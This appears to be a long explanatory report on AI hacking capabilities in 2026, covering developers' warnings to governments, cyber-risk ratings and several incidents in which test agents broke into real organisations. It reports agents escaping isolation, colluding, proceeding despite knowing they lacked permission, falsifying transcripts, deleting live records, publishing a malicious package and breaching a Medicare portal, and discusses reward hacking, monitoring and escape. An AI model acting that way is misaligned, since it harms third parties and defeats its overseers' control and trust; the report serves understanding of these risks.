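The part of the warning about Mythos is harder to judge. Nobody has publicly linked Mythos to a malicious attack, and attackers used less capable models in the documented campaigns. The evidence so far doesn't show whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger or whether limited release and safeguards kept Mythos away from attackers. Attackers didn't need Mythos, however, to run campaigns against hundreds of organisations. Break-ins by the developers' own models during testing are a separate matter, because no malicious user was involved.

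### What the public record could miss

A developer can see only how people use its own models. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in 2025, and it matters more now that attackers can choose among capable open-weight models. When someone runs such a model on their own computer, no developer receives the conversation. The system Google described ran some models this way. Stolen API keys also help attackers avoid a developer's notice.

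Victims may not be able to tell that an agent attacked them. Their logs record logins and commands, and an agent can use the same commands as a person. Very fast activity is a clue, but an attacker could slow the agent down.

Several of the best-documented cases are also known in detail because the attackers were careless. Gambit found the Mexican attacker's conversations publicly accessible, and GreyNoise could study the PaperCut attacker's files. More careful groups, especially spies who want to remain in a network for years, are less likely to appear in such accounts. Governments may know of some of these groups. The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, the British assessment of AI and hacking, draws partly on classified intelligence.

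The record can also exaggerate the role of AI. Security companies benefit when customers fear AI attacks, and "AI-assisted" can describe anything from a translated email to an agent that takes over a network. Anthropic chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical of misuse, so they can't show what share of attacks now involve agents.

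## Break-ins by AI models during testing

In 2026, AI models also broke into real organisations' systems when no attacker had told them to. Most of these cases began in hacking tests, in which developers reduce a model's safeguards to measure its full ability.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious case happened in July at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, the test in which a model must build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release.

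The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems to reach the internet and exchange messages. From 11 July, they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and login details for the company's messaging platform. Over the following week, agents also gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

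Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert three days later. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not connect its test to the break-in until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people who responded didn't know how significant those earlier observations were. They fixed the faults they found, and OpenAI resumed testing.

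### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

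In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to find out how the test was scored. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret strings that ExploitGym requires, but they expected a further check on whether they had obtained the strings legitimately. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

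Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents had a large computing budget and no legitimate solution, so they kept looking for other ways to pass.

Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined it anyway. One waited until another agent told it to go ahead, although no person had given approval. Other agents refused to take part. So what the models had learned about respecting limits affected some of them, but not reliably enough to prevent the attack.

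The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the researchers say that, apart from removals disclosed in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The exact numbers are uncertain, but the records leave little doubt that hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack.

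### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the training for Astra, which it later rated Critical. It delayed its largest training run until 28 August. It also tightened the isolation of its systems and locked away the research model. It began to require monitoring of models' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

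OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it made that estimate after studying the incident, and it acknowledges that future incidents may look different. It also built a simulation using ExploitGym's hardest tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the simulation around a failure it already knew about.

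### Cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three break-ins. The search had missed some runs, and in August, while gathering records for METR to review, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which it disclosed in September. A much wider search then found no other case as serious.

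All four happened in capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular, the company that later tested GPT-6 Astra. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

- **Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January):** the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.
- **Claude Opus 4.7:** in four runs, the model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It reached a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted some records.
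- **Claude Mythos 5:** the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get into its database.
- **An internal research model:** after failing to reach its fictional target, the model scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

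In the first three cases it disclosed, Anthropic found that the models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The cases show that a model can do real damage with such techniques if it reaches poorly protected systems, but not that Claude can break into well-protected ones.

Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during an Irregular test. The model guessed passwords in one case and used publicly available credentials in the other two, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). It stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Google confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, although Irregular said it had notified the relevant developers in late July. Meta confirmed a similar case in August, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company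 during testing* (CNN, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and found no resulting harm.

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for outside testers, who must check that a test is sealed off and that its tasks can be solved, tell the model which systems it may attack, and monitor the model as it works.

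### The Australian Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into the Medicare site and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

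This case differs from the others because the agent's task was research, and nobody had asked it to attack anything. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has permission to attack a target, though it may be wrong about which one.

The break-in happened on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

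Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). OpenAI apologised for both the break-in and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

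### Which explanations the evidence supports

The developers have blamed misconfigured tests, the models' false belief that they were in a simulation, and the models' willingness to cause harm to complete a task.

Misconfiguration explains how the models in Irregular's tests reached real companies. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Irregular admitted to human error in naming the fictional company and that internet access was open by mistake. Google therefore did not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned. But misconfiguration can't fully explain the Hugging Face case, where the agents had to break through OpenAI's isolation, and it doesn't explain AISI's case, where the testers had chosen to allow internet access.

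In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been "arguably reasonably" mistaken about where they were. In September, it decided that it had put too much weight on what the models said they believed.

Anthropic changed its view partly because of experiments on the Mythos 5 case. Its researchers restarted the model from points in the recorded attack and added clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When other copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same outputs without the earlier part of the run, they were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue.

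Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that its target was a real company rather than a simulated one. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests that clearer instructions would have helped.

The research model stopped its attack, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the case, which makes the original result less reassuring. Gemini may also have stopped by chance, and three cases are too few to show that it would stop reliably.

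The explanation with the broadest support is that the models pursued their tasks recklessly. It fits Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the agents at Hugging Face that went ahead despite knowing they lacked permission. It also fits the Medicare agent, though the public knows less about its reasoning. In several cases, the model had first failed to complete its task in the intended way.

Training may have encouraged the break-ins. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training then reinforced it. To test the idea, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test and attack outside systems, while Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour,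 but not that it caused any particular break-in. Anthropic found no single cause for what Mythos 5 did.

Anthropic now blames the four break-ins by its models on both set-up mistakes and recklessness. Sealed tests would have prevented them, and a more careful model would have stopped even with internet access. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face case. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's cases independently.

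### What the incidents add to the warnings

Developers had mostly warned about criminals and hostile states using their models. These cases showed that a developer's own testing can lead to an intrusion before a model has any customers.

The break-ins also provide some evidence about real networks that tests on simulated networks can't. Hugging Face had a working security team, but the agents still got into many of its servers before the team stopped them. Axios reports that OpenAI expects attackers to deploy similar groups of agents deliberately in the near future.

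The incidents also raised the question of how soon a developer should tell the victims and their governments. Developers often took longer to notice a break-in than to report it.

| Case | Break-in | Developer identified it | Organisation informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | Had already detected it |
| Anthropic's first three disclosed cases | April or later | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it could reach |
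| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |

The two organisations that Anthropic reached on 27 July had not detected anything. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. A strict deadline, like those in some state incident-reporting laws, might have shortened the delay by about a month. To avoid the rest of the delay, OpenAI would have had to monitor the agent while it worked.

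The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice about the Hugging Face incident on 24 July. An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website five weeks earlier, but the government did not learn of it until September.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. The state accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

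Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, return money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices the state calls risky, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying and disclosing such behaviour. It also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

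The cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta support OpenAI's claim that the problem is common. But they don't settle Bonta's more specific charge that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own account gives that charge some support, since one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet about six weeks before the break-in. Whether OpenAI also deceived the public depends on what it had promised about its safeguards and what it knew at the time.

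## What developers told governments and the public

OpenAI had been warning the public about its models' hacking ability for seven months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic was privately warning US officials by March 2026. Companies or named executives gave some warnings openly, while others became public only through a leak or reporters' anonymous sources.

An on-the-record statement is the easiest to check, because the company has to stand by it. A leaked draft shows what someone at the company wrote, but the company may have planned to change it. Readers can't tell how much an anonymous source knew or what they stood to gain.

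| Date | Content | Audience | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI's coming models could reach High | Public | On the record |
| 26 March 2026 | Mythos is far ahead of other models at hacking | Public, but not yet published | Leaked document |
| 29 March | Mythos makes large-scale attacks much more likely in 2026 | US officials | Anonymous sources |
| 7 April | Anthropic is discussing Mythos's cyber abilities with US officials | Public | On the record |
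| April | Anthropic has briefed CISA and CAISI | US officials | Unnamed company official |
| 13 April | Other companies will soon have similar models | Public | On the record |
| April | OpenAI demonstrates GPT-5.4-Cyber | US and allied officials | Anonymous sources and named executives |
| 5 May | OpenAI gave early access to GPT-5.5 | US government | On the record |
| 26 June | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 | US government | On the record |
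| 27 August | Defenders have a limited window | Public | On the record |
| 9 October | AI executives expect a catastrophic event, probably a cyberattack | Inside the companies | Anonymous sources |

### OpenAI's notice of December 2025

OpenAI announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that it was planning as though each new model could reach the level of cyber capability it calls "High". It defined a High model as one that can either build working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

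As evidence, OpenAI reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. High scores on these challenges don't show that a model can break into a well-defended system, but such a rapid increase was a good reason to prepare for models that could.

OpenAI's notice dealt mainly with customers who might misuse a model. OpenAI wrote that such misuse might be possible with any company's frontier model and promised a programme to give vetted defenders better access. It did not warn that its own agents might break into other organisations during testing, so the notice gives little support to California's charge that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable.

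### The leaked Anthropic draft

On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One was a draft blog post announcing Mythos, according to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026). The company's publishing system made uploaded files public unless someone changed a setting.

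In the draft, Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. Anthropic expected a wave of models that could exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders", so it planned to give defenders access first.

The document is almost certainly genuine. Two outside security researchers found the files separately, and Anthropic acknowledged them as early drafts. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that two versions of the post later appeared online, identical except for the model's name, which Anthropic seems not to have settled on.

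An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed to Fortune that the company was testing a model with "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" and called the model a step change, but did not repeat the prediction about defenders.

### The Axios report

Axios published *AI's looming cyber nightmare* three days later, on 29 March. The report attributes its general claim, that several companies would soon release models very good at hacking, to unnamed "top AI and government officials" who spoke to Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei.

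Axios gave no source specifically for its sentence about Anthropic's private warning, so readers can't tell whether it came from someone at Anthropic, an official who heard the warning, or both. Axios also didn't report which officials Anthropic had warned, when, or whether it put anything in writing. The prediction that a large-scale attack could come in 2026 is from one person briefed on "the coming models", who may not have meant Mythos in particular.

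The most alarming descriptions, such as "a hacker's dream weapon", are Axios's own. Its only quotations from Anthropic about Mythos came from the leaked draft. Axios cited no test results for the model, and much of its report is about the separate danger of employees connecting their own AI agents to their employers' systems.

The report is therefore reasonable evidence that Anthropic warned officials, but weak evidence of exactly what it told them. The phrase "much more likely" is also hard to interpret without an estimate of how likely a large-scale attack was before.

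The timing of the warning is also uncertain. Citing Axios, Nolan (2026) wrote on 10 April in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* that Anthropic had warned officials at least a month earlier. If so, Anthropic warned them before the leak, when there was no public alarm to respond to.

### What Anthropic confirmed

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April, it said it was discussing Mythos Preview's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials, ITPro reported. An unnamed Anthropic official then told Defense One, for its article *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws*, that the company had briefed senior officials across the government, including at CISA and CAISI, and had made it a priority to involve them early.

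These statements confirm that the briefings took place and what they were about. Neither includes the prediction of large-scale attacks in 2026 that Axios reported.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a conference on 13 April that "the government has to know about this stuff" and that Anthropic would brief officials on its next models too, according to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026). Clark also called Mythos "not a special model". He predicted that other companies would have similar systems in a few months and that Chinese open-weight models would follow a year to a year and a half later, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

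Four days after that, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House for a meeting that both sides confirmed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration wanted wider access to Mythos. Defense One had also heard that intelligence agencies wanted to use AI to find weaknesses in networks. Some of the officials Anthropic briefed about the danger therefore also wanted to use the product.

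Anthropic may have talked to officials partly to improve its relationship with the government, as well as to protect the public. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow some military uses of its models, and President Trump had tried to stop federal agencies from using Claude. This possible motive doesn't make the warnings false.

### What OpenAI told governments

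OpenAI's private briefings to governments in April look more like product demonstrations than warnings. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that the company showed GPT-5.4-Cyber to about 50 federal cyber defenders at an event in Washington. OpenAI was also briefing state governments and the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Officials who wanted to use the model had to pass the same vetting as commercial customers.

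That month, OpenAI warned in a public action plan that advanced hacking ability was unlikely to stay with a few American labs for long, which is close to what Clark had said. OpenAI had drawn up the plan after talks with federal and state officials.

On 5 May, Reuters reported that OpenAI had given the US government early access to GPT-5.5 for national security testing (Rozen, 2026: *OpenAI provided GPT-5.5 to US for national security testing, executive said*). Reuters attributed this to a LinkedIn post by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. The report gives no test results and does not name the agency that did the testing.

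More is public about GPT-5.6. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI previewed the model to the government for about a month before the limited release on 26 June, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, held meetings at the White House in early June. OpenAI told the public that the most capable version, Sol, was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. AISI's later tests broadly fit that description, since Sol nearly completed an attack on a weakly defended network but never took over the hardened one.

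OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). But in the launch announcement, it argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. Six weeks later, OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra.

### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about other American developers. Nolan reported that Google was among the first companies to receive Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Google has also published research on attackers' use of AI. Google and Meta have both confirmed break-ins by their own models during tests.

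There is no public account of Google, Meta or Elon Musk's xAI warning officials in private about the hacking ability of a particular unreleased model. They may have done so without the public learning of it, since Anthropic's warnings first became known through anonymous sources.

### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August, OpenAI published on its website an open letter it had signed with more than 100 other organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Hugging Face. OpenAI's list of signatories that day did not include Meta, xAI or xAI's owner, SpaceX. The list included no reasons for absences, and other organisations could still apply to sign.

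OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months. Its signatories argue that defenders have limited time to use the same AI to fix weaknesses that have built up over years. They don't estimate how long, although news reports took this to mean months.

The signatories ask governments to:

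- coordinate cyber defence at local, national and international levels, and share usable intelligence about threats through existing channels;
- pay for cyber defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or money;
- speed up the expansion of trusted access programmes, through which vetted defenders get more capable models;
- give hospitals, water utilities and local governments defensive AI, authorised testing and hands-on help;
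- impose costs on attackers.

The town hall with one technician would gain most from the hands-on help, because it can't use a list of new flaws if nobody has time to fix them. The signatories also ask frontier AI companies for "significant funding" and support for poorly resourced defenders. However, Pacifici pointed out that the signatories made no commitments, set no deadlines and promised no specific investments. The letter is therefore strong evidence of the companies' shared public position, but much weaker evidence that they would act on it.

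Nearly all the new duties they propose would fall on defenders or require public funding. They do not ask governments to test models before release, license developers or restrict what developers can sell.

Six weeks later, Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for a public revolt after a catastrophic AI event, according to a second-hand account in *The Clause That Can’t Fire* (Herbst, 2026). They thought the event would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. They were also trying to educate members of Congress to shape the rules that would follow. OpenAI replied that its exercises covered a range of scenarios and treated none as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

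### Whether the warnings are advertising

Critics argue that a company that calls its product dangerous also tells customers that it is powerful. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes this argument about warnings of human extinction. It applies at least as well to hacking, because a bank that believes Mythos can break into its systems has a reason to want Mythos to look for weaknesses before attackers do.

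The leak gives this argument some support. Nolan reported that the draft already had headings and a publication date, as if for a product launch, so Anthropic meant to announce the danger and the product together. The same files included plans for a retreat where chief executives of European companies would try unreleased Claude features. After the leak, shares in several security companies fell 5% to 11% because investors feared such models would reduce demand for existing security products.

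Another complaint is that outsiders had to take Anthropic's word. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), the technology writer Om Malik notes that a *mythos* in ancient Greek was a story people received rather than checked, and argues that Anthropic wanted the public to treat its claims the same way. Malik had a point about the April announcement, since Anthropic was still keeping nearly all its findings secret. Some commentators claimed more than Anthropic did. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, repeated a security company founder's assertion that the model could stay hidden in a system indefinitely, an ability that none of Anthropic's published tests had measured.

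Outsiders checked the central claim, which is the best reply to Malik. AISI tested Mythos Preview within days of the announcement and called it a "step up" over earlier models. Even David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who often accused Anthropic of scaremongering, thought this warning was "more on the real side" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). Clark also said that Mythos was not special, which is hard to explain as advertising because he was telling customers that they could soon buy something similar elsewhere.

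Anthropic also put itself at a commercial disadvantage by keeping Mythos Preview from most customers. It did not offer the public a comparable model until it released Fable 5 nine weeks later. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had tested nearly as well as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic's $100 million in credits covered the cost of Glasswing partners' security research.

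This cost is easy to overstate. Anthropic wrote in the leaked draft that the model was expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so it might have delayed a wide launch anyway. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because it sets the price of its own service. They also introduced the model to some of the world's largest software buyers.

Nobody outside Anthropic can separate its concern about safety from its wish to sell the model, and it may well have both. The critics have shown that Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate, but the tests show that the model's ability was real. The tests can't show that the model made a large-scale attack "much more likely".

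### Whether the warnings favour the largest companies

Some people also suspect that developers want regulation that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes this as the most popular cynical explanation. According to the theory, if AI is unsafe, governments may trust only a few well-connected companies to build it. Alexander rejects the theory because experts with no ties to large AI companies are just as worried, the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and it would be a very bad plot.

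The first two reasons concern AI risk in general. For example, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster. That result is little help in judging whether a particular claim about hacking is accurate.

The third reason fits what happened in 2026. After Anthropic's warnings, officials became more concerned and examined new models more closely. Some of Trump's allies blamed Anthropic for this, according to WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. One complained that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". If Anthropic had hoped for rules that would hold back only its rivals, it misjudged badly, since the government restricted Anthropic's models as well as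 OpenAI's.

The open letter doesn't fit the theory well either, because it doesn't call for licences. The companies behind it could still benefit, since OpenAI and Anthropic run trusted access programmes and would gain customers if a government expanded such programmes.

Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Nolan that the most striking thing about Mythos was how much everyone relied on a few private companies that don't answer to the public. That objection would hold even if Anthropic meant well and chose perfectly which defenders to help. Some open-source developers wanted Anthropic to release Mythos to everyone so that it wouldn't make that choice, but a wide release would also have helped attackers.

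### Whether known controls can manage the threat

Many security specialists accept that the models are capable but object to the tone of the warnings. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, complains in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that people use cybersecurity as an excuse for arguments about AI doom. Matt Hartman, formerly a senior official at CISA, points to the familiar measures of monitoring what agents do, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour, but accepts that these would make agents slower and less capable.

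These measures would have helped against the break-ins during testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since adopted several of them. The measures do less against a criminal with an open-weight model, who has no reason to limit the agent's permissions, so the victim has to supply the controls.

The open letter recommends much the same measures, including strong access controls and giving each user only the permissions they need. SentinelOne signed it, so the two camps agree more than their language suggests. They disagree mainly about whether organisations will act in time. The specialists have good evidence that basic defences work, since these stopped most of the exploits in ExploitGym. But the letter's view also has support, because organisations install patches slowly and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-designed network when nobody was watching it.

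The specialists' objections are most persuasive against the most extreme claims. A former Anthropic employee had said that people could not "unplug" a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, who once worked for GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need what are effectively supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. That is a strong argument against the idea that a model could escape and run on ordinary computers. But a model can do harm without copying itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running on OpenAI's computers.

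In a September essay, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning", because Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break into so many machines, stay on them or escape the police. No published test comes close to supporting his claim, which goes much further than anything Anthropic is known to have told officials in March.

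### How the predictions have turned out

Developers have been most accurate about how fast models would improve. OpenAI rated a model High two months after its December notice, although that rating was its own assessment. Clark expected rivals to match Mythos within a few months. GPT-5.5 came close within weeks, and by September GPT-6 Astra had outscored Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 on ExploitGym. Clark's forecast about Chinese open-weight models can't be judged until the second half of 2027 at the earliest.

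Their predictions about attacks are harder to judge. The open letter's signatories predicted more widespread attacks. The PaperCut break-ins, which began four days after the letter, and the campaigns that followed fit that prediction, but the signatories gave no figure to test it against. Anthropic's draft prediction that attackers would far outpace defenders has not clearly come true, since by November British officials had not seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries.

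## How developers rate models and limit who can use them

A public warning commits a developer to very little, but a rating under its own safety policy should commit it to more, because the policy attaches conditions to each level. OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, well before any model approached its cyber thresholds. OpenAI tests and rates its own models, with some evidence from outside testers. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders decide.

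### What the ratings mean

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can build exploits for zero-days of every severity in many hardened systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone. A model could meet the first condition by building exploits without ever entering a network. It could meet the second without a zero-day if it found a new way to combine ordinary mistakes into a whole intrusion. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many" or what makes an attack new, so the rating depends heavily on judgement.

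The High level, below Critical, requires much less independence, since a model can qualify by giving people meaningful help with complex intrusions. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Some secondary accounts wrongly say the first was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also rated High but released four months later.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework based its cyber threshold on how much extra harm attackers could do with a model's help, so a model could cross it without acting on its own. Anthropic's policy that year listed cyber operations as a danger that might need stronger safeguards, but set no threshold. Anthropic nevertheless restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026.

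### GPT-6 Astra, from test result to release

On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It told the public the next day. OpenAI was cautious to act without waiting for proof. If the worry had turned out to be wrong, it would have lost a few weeks, a small loss compared with the harm that waiting could have caused.

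OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules on isolated test environments, limited network access and encryption of the model. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. These steps were in addition to the two-week training pause that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic, by contrast, argued that month in a 186-page report that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios saw this as a reversal because Anthropic had usually been more cautious than OpenAI in public.

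On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Its evidence included the exploit-building tests and Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. During those attacks, OpenAI's experts could step in for safety and check results, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could direct up to 64 subagents and search the web. The experiments are good evidence that Astra worked without human help, but weaker evidence that it can successfully attack "many" systems, because OpenAI described only two targets and Irregular had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened one.

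One of OpenAI's tests is also relevant to whether a developer can contain such a model. OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges built around the kinds of software that OpenAI uses inside its own systems, such as programs that control what a model can reach on the internet. Astra broke through 10, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke through one. OpenAI says it doesn't depend on this software alone, since further layers of isolation surround it.

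OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first notice. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, ordinary customers could use it for defensive work such as reviewing code for security problems, but OpenAI blocked them from using it to create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first.

To decide which safeguards it needed, OpenAI considered three catastrophes: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack that disrupts industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. It also considered harmful actions that Astra might take without any user asking. The Critical rating delayed the release and added conditions to it, but the company's leaders judged the safeguards sufficient for a public launch.

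### How well the safeguards work

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse harmful requests. Separate classifiers look for conversations about hacking, and a second AI system reads those conversations and blocks dangerous answers. OpenAI can also ban accounts it considers risky or make the model stricter for them.

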